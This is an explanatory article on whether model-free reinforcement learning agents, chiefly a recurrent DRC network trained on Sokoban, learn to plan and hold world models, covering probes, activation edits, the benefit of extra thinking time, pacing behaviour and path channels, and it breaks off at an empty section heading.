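# Planning and world models that arise inside model-free reinforcement learning agents

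## What model-free agents are and what would count as planning inside one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward. The agent tries actions, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions that bring more reward become more likely. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, the agent receives no description of how its environment works, and no part of the training is designed to produce one. *Model-based* systems have such a description. A model-based chess program, for example, contains the rules of chess and uses them to try out continuations before it chooses a move.

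Researchers usually associate planning with model-based systems. But since 2019, several groups have argued that model-free agents can also learn to plan, and some have searched for plans in the numbers a trained agent computes when making a decision. They have most closely studied a neural network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. How far their claim holds depends a good deal on what "model-free", "plan" and "world model" mean, and researchers use each term in more than one way.

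### Learning from reward

At each time step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$, such as the position in a board game. The agent takes an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives a reward $R_t$. These *transition probabilities* are the rules by which the environment changes. In a puzzle without chance, each is 0 or 1. A *policy* $\pi$ maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action. In practice, the policy assigns a probability to every available action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities.

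The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of all later rewards with the distant ones scaled down:

$$G_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t} R_{t'}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Sokoban agent with $\gamma = 0.97$, which multiplies a reward fifty steps away by about 0.22. A *value function* estimates the expected return from a given state, and a *Q-function* estimates it for a given state and action.

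The Sokoban agents learned by an *actor-critic* method, which trains a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) side by side. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, the DeepMind paper that began this line of work, wrote the update to the network's parameters $\theta$ as a step in the direction

$$(g_t - v_\theta(h_t))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

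Here $h_t$ is the history of observations, $v_\theta(h_t)$ is the return the critic predicted, and $g_t$ is an estimate of the return that followed. The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make the action just taken more probable. If the critic predicted 6 and $g_t$ is 9, the bracket equals +3 and the update makes the action more probable. If $g_t$ is 4, the bracket equals −2 and the update makes the action less probable.

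This formula does not include the transition probabilities. They affect training only through the agent's experiences, and the update has no term for predicting the next state. So if a network trained this way contains information about how its environment changes, the most likely reason is that the information helped it choose actions that lead to more reward.

### Sokoban

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle on a grid. The version in these studies has an 8-by-8 playing area with walls, four boxes and four targets, and the player must get every box onto a target. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box is behind it, neither the player nor the box moves. The player cannot pull boxes.

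Bush and colleagues gave their agent a reward of +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for getting all four into place, and −0.01 for each step. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, who worked mostly at the research organisation FAR.AI, used the same rewards but increased the penalty to 0.1 per step. An attempt ends after about 120 steps if the player has not finished.

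Because the player cannot pull boxes, some pushes cannot be undone. Moving a box out of a corner would require the player to stand inside the wall, so a box in a corner that is not a target makes the level unsolvable, although the player can keep moving until time runs out. Other traps are less obvious. Bush and colleagues built a set of levels in which one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns +1 immediately but permanently blocks the corridor. To solve the level, the agent must first push that box out of the way. This longer solution earns a higher discounted return (at $\gamma = 0.97$, the +10 for finishing is still worth about 3 from forty steps away), but an agent that considers only the next reward will never collect the +10.

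An agent could in principle play Sokoban well without planning. The whole board is in view, so the best move is always some function of the current position, and a large enough set of learned rules could compute that function. A policy that maps situations to actions without representing any future step is called a *reactive policy*. A good one is hard to find for Sokoban. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle. Memorising solutions is also unlikely to work, because the training set holds 900,000 generated levels. But there might still be rules that are good enough for nearly all levels of this size, so a high score alone can't show whether an agent plans.

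### Three things "model-free" can mean

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, defines model-free methods as those that do not construct a model of the system's dynamics as part of solving the problem. Readers can easily mistake this definition of the method for a description of the finished network, and so overlook the question of whether the network has learned a model during training.

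The designers of a model-free agent neither give it a model of its environment nor train one as a separate part, which anyone can confirm by reading the training code. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is given the rules of its games, whereas a model-free Sokoban agent sees only the board and the reward. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, isn't given the rules but learns a model and searches with it. Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1991, also learns its model from experience. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) uses AlphaZero as its example of model-based learning with a known model and Dyna as its example with a learned one.

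"Model-free" can also mean that the trained network contains no model, so that an investigator could not recover from its weights or activations what an action does to the environment. Checking this requires examining the network, because the training code does not show what training produced. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that the designers of a model-based system decide where the model sits, so its location is known, while for model-free systems there are only reports of internal structures that look like representations of the world. For example, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found parts of a transition model in the weights of a Sokoban network. If they are right, that network was designed and trained as model-free but still contains part of a model.

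An agent's ability to plan can come partly from its network's architecture rather than from training. Before 2019, several groups had built networks whose structure copies a planning algorithm, such as tree search or dynamic programming, and trained them by model-free methods. Guez and colleagues wanted to see what happens without that built-in structure, so they used the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network assembled from generic parts that runs several internal passes before each move. Even this design is not neutral. In *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of his group's work, Thomas Bush points out that the DRC's memory is laid out as a grid, which suits a puzzle in which everything happens between neighbouring squares.

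### Rival definitions of planning

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates *background planning*, in which an agent uses a model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment, from *decision-time planning*, in which the agent uses the model to choose what to do now. The dispute over model-free agents is about decision-time planning.

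Under the classical definition, an agent plans by using an explicit model to consider possible futures and pick a sequence of actions that leads to its goal. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* describes a model as giving the agent *reversible access* to the dynamics. In Sokoban, an agent with a model can simulate one push, then go back and simulate a different one, whereas a push on the real board may be permanent. But if planning requires an explicit model, a model-free agent cannot plan by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

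Guez and colleagues objected that this ties planning to a mechanism, when people care about foresight. If a network learns to imitate a planner's choices almost perfectly, should we say it is not planning? They proposed judging by behaviour and named properties that a planner should have. It should cope with new situations drawn from a vast space of combinations, because it can work out an answer on the spot. It should learn from relatively little data, because the rules of a game are easier to learn than the value of every position. It should also do better when it has more time to think before acting.

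The trouble with the behavioural definition is that other mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Consider extra thinking time. A recurrent network that needs several passes merely to carry information from one side of the board to the other would also profit from more passes, whether or not it ever represented a future move. Bush and colleagues raised the general worry, that planning-like behaviour might come from complex learned heuristics, and returned to mechanism without insisting on an explicit model. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions, and count an agent as planning if it

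- forms plans,
- evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
- is influenced by them when it acts.

The agent may make the prediction by any method. According to the paper, neuroscientists define planning in much the same way, as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

The evaluation condition is the hardest to establish. Bush and colleagues' evidence for it was largely examples in which the route they decoded from the network first passed through a spot where the agent could not follow it, then changed into a longer route that worked. This looks like evaluation, but the same change would appear if the network replaced a rough guess with a better one without ever comparing the two.

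Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) distinguish between a plan and search. A *plan* is a sequence of future actions. *Search* is a process that generates several full or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. An agent can have a plan without having searched for it, as a commuter can have a route to work without comparing alternatives each time. Let $z_t$ be the network's internal state at time $t$, let $s_k$ be a possible later state of the environment, and let $m$ be a simple model such as a logistic regression. They define the network as causally representing its plan if $m(z_t, s_k)$ predicts, accurately enough on average, the action $a_k$ that the agent takes in $s_k$, and if changing $z_t$ changes the later actions in the way that $m$ predicts.

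Under this definition, a plan can be a set of conditional facts, such as "a box on this square will go right", instead of a numbered list of moves. Bush and colleagues looked inside their agent for separate records of its action at each step from one to ten ahead, and found little more than they could have read off the board itself. The agent appears to organize its plan by square rather than by time.

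Researchers using different definitions have reached different conclusions about networks of the same design. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that their network holds a plan but does not search. They did not find any internal record of how good each plan is, and extra thinking time did not help most on the levels where A\*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine the most positions. Bush and colleagues described a process resembling search from both ends, the boxes and the targets. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) adopts the stronger reading and describes the network as proposing and evaluating candidate sequences of actions. Taufeeque's and Bush's groups both saw plans that improve from pass to pass, so their observations conflict less than their conclusions do. They required different amounts of evidence before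 using the word "search".

*Look-ahead* is a weaker notion. An agent looks ahead when it uses representations of future moves or states to choose its current action, whether or not it compares alternatives. A network can look one or two moves ahead along a single line of play without searching.

### Records of the present and predictors of change

"World model" has a weak sense and a strong sense. Li and colleagues define the weak one with some care. Let $W$ be the world, $\alpha$ the observation process that turns the world into the network's input, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns the input into internal activations. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are two suitably simple functions, $\varphi$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the activations to $M$, with

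$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

In words, reading $M$ off the network gives the same result as looking at the world directly and simplifying it. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network holds the robot's position on a floor plan. The restriction to simple functions matters because with a complicated enough $g$, an investigator could extract almost anything from almost any network and would learn about $g$ instead of the network.

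This definition requires only that the network represent the current state, and the effects of actions are explicitly left to future work. *State representation* is a less confusing name for it. In reinforcement learning, a world model has traditionally meant something stronger, namely information from which one can recover the probabilities of the next states, given a state and an action. The theorems on when a capable agent must contain a world model use this stronger sense and add a bound on the error. A Sokoban network that stores the position of every box has a state representation. It has a world model if one can also recover from it that pushing a box to the right moves it one square, and that nothing happens when a wall is in the way.

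A stored plan is not by itself a world model. The record "a box will leave this square to the right" describes what will happen under the agent's own policy, whereas a world model also has to cover pushes the agent will never make. Bush makes a similar distinction in his summary, calling the DRC's memory an implicit model that does enough to support planning but not a true world model, because the network does not approximate the full dynamics of the puzzle. Good performance does not imply that an agent has either kind of model. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that calling such a table a model of the game would be unhelpful.

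### Reading a network and editing it

A neural network computes its output through intermediate numbers called *activations*. In a recurrent network such as the DRC, some of these, the *hidden state*, carry over from one step to the next. A plan that lasts for many moves would have to be stored there. Researchers usually look for such a plan with a *linear probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from the activations.

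Bush and colleagues used a probe to predict whether the agent would push a box off a given square later in the episode and, if so, in which direction. The probe chooses between five answers: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers ran the trained agent for 3,000 episodes and recorded the 32 activations $g$ that one layer of the network holds for each square. They could label each recording only after seeing what the agent did in the rest of the episode. For each answer, the probe has a list of 32 weights $w_k$, which it multiplies with $g$ to get a score $w_k^{T} g$. It returns the answer with the highest score. The probe has only 160 weights, too few to memorise much. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 further episodes.

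The researchers measured the probes' success by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the five possible answers and averages the results with equal weight. The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would be highly accurate, but its macro F1 could not exceed 0.2. The trained probes scored above 0.86 for box pushes at every layer, according to Bush's summary, and above 0.8 for a similar fact about the agent's own path.

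Such scores mean little without a baseline, because a probe can learn to work out the answer from information about the board that remains in the activations, even if the network never did. Bush and colleagues therefore trained baseline probes on the raw board, and these scored only about 0.25 for box pushes and 0.2 for the agent's path. Li and colleagues make the same comparison part of their definition, counting a world model as learned only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. They warn that this condition fails more often than one would expect. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of relations such as country and capital, so finding that map inside a language model is not by itself evidence that the model worked it out.

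The baseline comparison is uneven because the raw input for one square consists of seven numbers about that square, while the network's 32 numbers can include information from the whole board. When the two spaces differ greatly in size, Li and colleagues suggest a stricter control, which replaces the network with a random function and checks whether a probe can still extract the fact.

Even a probe that beats every baseline shows only that the information is present, and later layers may not use it. Li and colleagues describe the simplest case, a network in which one part of the activations holds the world model and only the other part connects to the output. Something close to this does occur in practice. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict the next box that the agent would move, and it reached an F1 of 74%. When they edited the activations to change the probe's output, the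 agent's behaviour changed to match in only 5.5% of cases. Their probe for box directions reached an F1 of 86%, and the behaviour changed to match in 49% of cases, or 82% when they counted success with any of the alternative directions that did not wreck the level.

Edits of this kind are called *interventions*. Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for an answer to the activations at a square, so $g$ becomes $g + w_k$. In levels with a short and a long route, they added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one. An agent that acts on the stored plan should then take the long route, which it otherwise has no reason to do. Since almost any disturbance can change what a network does, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size. At the last layer, the edits sent a box along the long route in 81% of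 trials, against 4% for random vectors. At the first layer the figures were 56% and 32%, so the effect there is much less impressive than the 56% alone would suggest.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. A weak edit may do nothing, a strong one may push the activations to values that never occurred in training, and an edit at one square leaves contradictory information at the others. The probe can also be inaccurate. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that earlier probes had put part of their weight on activations that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the plan-carrying activations directly raised the success rate for the agent's own movements from 21% to 53%, so much of the plan's apparent lack of influence was due to imprecise probes. Even a successful edit does not show whether the plan came from a search or a remembered guess, because the agent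 would follow either one. To distinguish them, researchers have to track how the plan forms from one pass to the next.

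## Sokoban agents that solve more puzzles when given time to think

Most of the behavioural evidence for planning in model-free agents comes from the DRC, a network that Guez and colleagues introduced. A trained DRC solves more Sokoban levels if experimenters make it wait a few steps before its first move. Neither the board nor the network's weights change during the wait, so the gain has to come from further computation on the same position.

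### One move through the DRC

A DRC(D,N) has D recurrent layers and runs through all of them N times before each move. Researchers have mostly studied DRC(3,3).

The image of the board first enters an *encoder* made of two convolutional layers. A convolution computes a new value for every square from a small patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The encoder's output $e_t$ is a grid shaped like the board, with 32 numbers per square. These numbers form 32 *channels*, each of which is a map of the whole board with one number per square.

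This grid goes to a stack of ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a standard recurrent network that uses *gates* to control what enters and leaves its memory. A ConvLSTM keeps its memory as a grid and computes everything by convolution. At layer $d$ and tick $n$ it does the following:

$$c_d^n = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot \tanh\!\left(W * [e_t,\; h_{d-1}^{n},\; h_d^{n-1}] + b\right), \qquad h_d^n = o \odot \tanh(c_d^n)$$

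The layer keeps a memory $c$ and passes on an output $h$. Here $*$ means convolution over 3-by-3 patches, and $\odot$ means multiplying two grids number by number. The gate $f$ sets how much of the old memory stays, $i$ sets how much new content enters, and $o$ sets how much of the memory appears in the output. The layer computes the gates by further convolutions over the same three inputs: the encoded board, the output of the layer below, and its own output from the previous tick.

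If $s$ collects the $c$ and $h$ of all layers, and $F_\theta$ is one pass through the stack, then a whole move is

$$s_t = \underbrace{F_\theta(F_\theta(\dots F_\theta}_{N \text{ times}}(s_{t-1}, e_t) \dots, e_t), e_t)$$

Each layer has its own weights, which are reused on every tick, so DRC(3,3) applies nine layers in sequence before each action. The network starts each step from $s_{t-1}$, the state left by the previous step, so it can continue an unfinished computation. Each extra step of waiting gives it three more ticks.

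Two more connections help information travel. The *top-down connection* feeds the last layer's output into the first layer at the next tick. *Pool-and-inject* takes the mean and maximum of each channel over the whole board, mixes them linearly and copies the result to every square. A 3-by-3 convolution moves information only one square at a time, so without pool-and-inject, information travels nine squares per move in DRC(3,3). That is enough to cross the 8-by-8 playing area in a straight line, but not to trace a long winding route. Pool-and-inject reaches every square at once, but loses the positions of the features it pools. When Guez and colleagues removed it, the network learned more slowly at first but ended at the same level. Removing the top-down connection made training runs vary more and slightly lowered the final score.

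After the last tick, an output head flattens the top layer's grid and the encoded board into one list and passes it through a layer of 256 units. The head then produces a probability for each action and an estimate of the position's value.

The network is small: Taufeeque and colleagues counted 1.29 million parameters in their DRC(3,3). Guez and colleagues had reported about 2 million in 2019, but they confirmed privately to Taufeeque's team that some of their published counts were typos.

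### Training

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with IMPALA, a distributed actor-critic method. Two hundred copies of the agent play levels in parallel and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the weights. Because the weights keep changing, the experience always comes from a slightly outdated policy. V-trace corrects for this by weighting each step according to how likely the current policy is to take the same action. The learner passes errors back through stretches of 20 moves, so training can directly adjust what the network stores at one move for use many moves later.

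The result depends on such details. Taufeeque and colleagues trained for two billion environment steps and matched the 2019 learning curves for the DRC(3,3), but not for the smaller DRC(1,1), which was less stable when they trained it. They also cite another group's replication, in which the agent learned more slowly and reached a lower peak. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a plain-language account of the project, adds that agents trained in preliminary runs with PPO, another common actor-critic algorithm, solved substantially fewer levels.

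### The 2019 comparison

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with six other networks on levels not used in training. The table gives the percentage each solved after 20 million and one billion training steps.

| Network | Design | 20 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | repeated ConvLSTM layers | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | very deep convolutional network without memory | 14 | 96 |
| CNN | shallower convolutional network without memory | 25 | 92 |
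| I2A | explicit learned model, used to imagine 15 steps ahead | 21 | 84 |
| 1D LSTM(3,3) | three layers and three ticks, but the memory is a flat list | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | network shaped like a search tree | 1 | 57 |
| Value iteration network | network shaped like a dynamic-programming algorithm | 12 | 56 |

Every network with built-in planning scored below plain convolutional networks without it. The comparison somewhat favours the DRC, because Guez and colleagues tuned its training settings on Sokoban. I2A had also reached 90% in its original paper, where it trained on an endless supply of fresh levels and its model was trained separately beforehand. But neither point explains the full gap to the DRC's 99%.

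The flat LSTM also repeats its layers and has a memory, yet its solve rate is 25 percentage points lower than the DRC's. Extra passes are evidently not enough, and a memory laid out like the board helps a great deal. The ResNet's 96% solve rate makes it hard to infer planning from the score, since this network keeps no memory between moves and computes each move in a single pass.

Most of these levels are fairly easy, so Guez and colleagues built a harder set, called "medium". They trained a small network, a DRC(1,1), whose memory they erased at every step, let it try each new level ten times, and kept only the levels it never solved. The ResNet does much worse than the DRC(3,3) on these levels. In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, the DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of the medium levels and the ResNet solved 59.4%, compared with 99.3% and 97.9% of the ordinary levels.

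Having many layers in sequence mattered more than repeating them within a move. A DRC(9,1), with nine separate layers and one tick, learned more slowly than the DRC(3,3) but reached a similar score on ordinary levels and a better one when both trained on medium levels (94% against 91.5%). A single layer repeated nine times did worse. On the hardest set, the DRC(9,1) solved 80% of levels in under 48 minutes of computing, while a conventional tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

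Guez and colleagues then tested the networks on unfamiliar levels. They trained on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels and measured the *generalisation gap*, the difference between the share of training levels solved and the share of new levels solved. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5 points for the DRC(3,3) and 33.5 points for the DRC(1,1), even though the DRC(3,3) is larger and might be expected to memorise more. They also tested both networks on levels with seven boxes after training them only on levels with four. Performance fell by 3.5% for the DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for the DRC(1,1). The original I2A paper reported a 34% drop for its agent in the same test.

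These results are evidence that the agents did not memorise solutions, but they could still have learned good general rules for choosing moves, because the rules of Sokoban are the same with seven boxes as with four.

### Waiting before the first move

To test whether thinking time helps, Guez and colleagues took trained networks and replaced their first actions with "no-ops", which do nothing. The network received the same board for up to ten extra steps and could only update its memory. Five DRC networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, solved about 5% more of them with the extra steps, while a plain LSTM did not improve.

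Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7% at six thinking steps on medium levels. Further waiting brought nothing more, and beyond 16 steps the success rate dropped slightly. They then asked which levels the agent gained. These levels had longer optimal solutions than average, and on many of them the agent had gone wrong at the start. Without thinking time it put its first box on a target about four steps too early, collecting the +1 at once and often locking the level. With six thinking steps it placed the first three boxes later and finished the level. (It also placed the fourth box sooner on average, but this says little, because the researchers had selected levels on which the agent had failed without the wait.)

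In one recorded example of this mistake, the agent, given no extra time, pushes one box a square to the right, then moves a second box towards its target and blocks the path of a third. When given six thinking steps, it starts with the second box, while there is still room, and solves the level. In another example, the agent solves the level either way, but without the thinking steps it first wanders back and forth. In a third example, the agent pushes the boxes in a worse order after thinking and takes longer.

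The effect appears early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues measured it at many points during training as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of it had emerged within 70 million steps, under 4% of the full run. On hard levels it grew a little until about 200 million steps, then held steady, while on medium levels it slowly declined. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the first version of this work, had already reported that the effect fades only on comparatively easy levels. They later guessed that the network learns when it needs to think, and so depends less on being made to. It could also have learned to solve the easier levels in fewer passes. Bush and colleagues found that the plans they could decode from their own DRC emerged during the same part of training as its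 benefit from extra time, which suggests that the two are connected.

The benefit of thinking time has limits that an ordinary search algorithm would not have. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output head, the only part of the DRC tied to one board size, and ran the rest on larger levels designed by people. In most collections, two to four thinking steps helped a little and more did not. One level needed 128 steps, while the network solved another with up to 16 and failed it with 32 or more. They also built levels in which the agent has to take boxes through a long zig-zag corridor, which requires a long route but few choices. The network solved every one up to 15 by 15 squares and none from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it took. A systematic search would solve the larger ones given enough time, so the DRC seems unable to use extra thinking time to extend a route indefinitely.

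### Pacing

In normal play, no experimenter gives the agent extra time to think, but Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it often takes some by walking in a small circle and returning to where it started without changing the puzzle. They call this *pacing*. On medium levels, they recorded 13,702 such cycles after merging overlapping ones, and most began within the first five steps of a level.

Four moves spent pacing in circles each incur a penalty of 0.1, and the delay multiplies the value of the +10 for finishing by 0.97⁴, or about 0.89. Counting only the +10, an agent with a 70% chance of solving the level would need to raise that chance to about 79% to break even. So either training has failed to remove a bad habit, or the pacing has some benefit.

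Taufeeque and colleagues think that most of these cycles give the agent more time to compute. Consistent with this, giving the network six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. In a more targeted test, the researchers waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle and made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the path it would have taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps, which is the median solution length on the ordinary training levels. Apparently, the agent needed the extra time steps, and the walking itself contributed little.

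They also looked at the plan during cycles, using their probe for box directions. For every step inside a cycle, they picked a step at the same time in another episode where the agent was not pacing, because plans improve quickly at the start of a level regardless. On hard levels they found:

| | In a cycle | Outside a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plan at the start (F1) | 51.1% | 68.1% |
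| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces. Some of this faster improvement would probably occur whatever the agent was doing, because a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%. The distributions also overlap, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that some cycles are accidental.

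Their retraining experiment avoids this difficulty. The original agent had no way to stand still, so they trained new agents that could choose a no-op, with a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, while the penalty for a move was always 0.1. The agents stood still more when the penalty for it was smaller, which is unsurprising by itself, since any agent should prefer to waste time in the way that is penalized less. But the total number of steps spent in cycles, including no-ops, stayed nearly constant and even fell slightly. The new agents replaced walking in circles with standing still, as one would expect if they needed a certain amount of time and took it in whatever way carried the smallest penalty. The researchers left out cycles after the last box that the agent managed to place, because an agent in a locked level circles until time runs out.

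Taufeeque and colleagues describe pacing as deliberate, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They trained a probe to detect from the network's activations whether the agent was in a cycle. It reached an F1 of 31%, against 12.8% for always answering yes, and they concluded that the network probably does not represent that it is pacing. The results would also fit a simpler mechanism, in which no push stands out as the right one while the plan is unfinished, so the agent makes harmless moves until one does. Training would favour this over pushing a box too early, even if nothing in the network resembled a decision to stop and think.

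### Why training would keep a wasted move

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* models thinking as an action that changes only an internal "thought state" $\tau$ and gives no reward. It proves that an optimal policy never takes such an action. If a policy thinks for $k$ steps before acting, its return is $\gamma^k$ times what it would get by acting the same way immediately, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so an agent free to choose any action in any state should skip the thinking.

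Thinking can still help while the agent is learning. If the agent behaves badly in its present thought state $\tau$ but well in another state $\tau'$, an update will select the thought that moves it from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ whenever $\gamma v_\pi(s,\tau')$ exceeds the value of every ordinary action. In the paper's example, an agent in a corridor of ten positions begins with a good policy in one thought state and a bad one in the other. After one round of improvement, it switches from the bad thought state to the good one before walking to the goal. After four rounds it switches only when far from the goal, and after ten it never switches. The benefit of waiting in Sokoban fades in a similar order, disappearing first on the easier levels.

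On hard levels it does not fade, and the DRC still paces after two billion steps. This is probably because the theorem allows the policy to be any function, whereas a DRC has nine layers per move and cannot compute every function of the board in a single move. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) formalize this limit in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*. They call a policy *t-bounded* if a Turing machine can compute its action within $t(n)$ steps for a state described by $n$ bits. They prove that for any two budgets sufficiently far apart, some task exists on which every policy with the smaller budget does arbitrarily worse than the best policy with (roughly) the larger one. A second theorem covers policies that match the best one on all the training tasks but fail on infinitely many longer ones. Neither theorem proves that Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board is such a task.

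Their experiments extend the Sokoban results to 31 other tasks, including a box-moving game, a puzzle in which pressing a switch flips its neighbours, and simulated robot arms. They trained small recurrent networks that apply one block of weights between one and ten times before each action. On the hardest tasks, more passes raised success up to tenfold, though the gains often levelled off at around five passes. On one switch puzzle, the recurrent network with ten passes solved 72.3% of the levels, while a ResNet with about five times the parameters and twice the computation solved 0.3%. The improvement evidently came more from reusing one set of weights than from the total amount of computation. Repeating a block without gates did not improve results in the same way.

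Ghugare and colleagues also estimated when in an episode the extra passes are worth most. They took an agent that uses five passes and calculated how much value it would lose if an agent with one pass acted in its place for the next $n$ steps:

$$\mathrm{VoC}_n(s_0) = v_5(s_0) - \left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^n v_5(s_n)\right)$$

Here $v_5$ is the value function of the five-pass agent, and $r_k$ are the rewards the one-pass agent collects. In the box-moving game, the loss peaked in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero as the last boxes reached their places. Sokoban agents also pace early, when mistakes do the most damage.

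Most of the benefit of more passes comes from what they let the network compute, and little comes from better exploration during training. Ghugare and colleagues tested this by training a second network only on the experience of an agent with one pass. With five passes, the second network performed well, even though the one-pass agent did badly.

### A rival explanation of the same curves

Learned heuristics could still explain all these results. A network could compute, for every square, how many pushes a box there would need to reach a target. In such a network, the numbers spread outward from the targets by one square per layer, and a learned rule pushes boxes towards lower numbers unless the nearby squares match a known trap. In the first few ticks, only squares close to a target have useful numbers, so the agent pushes whichever box is near one. More ticks help most on levels with long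 solutions, and stop helping once the numbers settle. Before the numbers reach the boxes, the agent has no basis for choosing a push and moves in circles, which a few no-ops would prevent. The method doesn't depend on the particular level, so it should also work on new levels and with seven boxes.

The simplest version of this explanation cannot easily account for levels where one box must wait for another, because a map of distances ignores the other boxes. Learned rules about neighbouring boxes might compensate. The process could arguably be called planning, since value iteration also spreads values across a map, and textbooks count it as planning when it runs on an explicit model. But the hypothetical network holds no sequence of future actions and never compares one such sequence with another.

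The test can also miss planning. A ResNet starts afresh on every move, so it cannot benefit from no-ops, and the test counts it as not planning. Yet when Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on their ResNet's activations, it predicted the future directions of boxes with an F1 of 84.5%, about as well as a probe on the DRC. Telling the possibilities apart requires looking at what the memory contains. A plan has to match the pushes the agent later makes, whereas a map of distances is the same whichever box the agent pushes.

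## How the Sokoban network builds, prunes and chooses a plan

The DRC's memory holds routes, which a map of distances could not supply. In their ICLR 2026 paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the hidden state of their DRC(3,3) one channel at a time. Some channels are active on the squares from which a box will later move right, and other channels do the same for the other directions. To check this, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activity by linear regression. For the box channels, predictions from the current board alone had a correlation of 21% with the actual activity. Adding the agent's later moves raised the correlation to 66%.

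Because individual channels hold the plan, the researchers could also work out how a route forms by examining the weights between channels.

### Channels that hold the plan

The three layers have 96 hidden channels in total. Taufeeque and colleagues sorted them by eye and counted 59 *path channels*, of which 20 follow the boxes, 10 follow the agent and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mostly mark the targets and eight pick out the next move. The researchers could find no meaning in the remaining 21.

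Each direction has several path channels, partly to cover different time spans. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves roughly ten to fifty steps ahead. Suppose one box will cross a square going right, and a second box will later leave the same square going down. A single record per square could not hold both pushes. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel, while the active "right" channel keeps a gate closed in the short-term "down" channel. Once the first box has passed, the gate opens and the later push moves into the short-term channel.

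To test how they had sorted the channels, the researchers wiped the memory of chosen ones. At each step they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current board, so the channel could still contribute to the present move but carried nothing over from earlier ones. On medium levels, wiping all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and wiping the 37 others cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also wiped 37 path channels picked at random, which cut it by 41.3%. So the path channels carry most of what the agent needs to remember. The other 37 may still matter, because they include the next-move channels. The network computes these afresh at every step, so wiping their memory should have little effect even if the agent could not act without them.

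The researchers also edited channels on 10,000 recorded moves to make the agent act differently, and compared the results with edits made through the linear probes of 2024:

| What they edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, after pooling over the board | 99.7 |
| Next-move channels, before pooling | 98.9 |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1 |
| Box path channels | 86.3 |
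| Agent path channels | 53.2 |
| Box directions, through a probe | 82.5 |
| Agent directions, through a probe | 20.7 |

The values in the first two rows were almost certain to be high, because the output layer computes the move from these channels. For boxes, the improvement over the probe is so small that the margins of error overlap. Both figures use the lenient count, which accepts any of the alternative directions. The 53% for the agent's own path is probably an underestimate, because the agent channels matter only when the agent walks without pushing, and the researchers did not exclude the other moves.

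### Starting and lengthening a route

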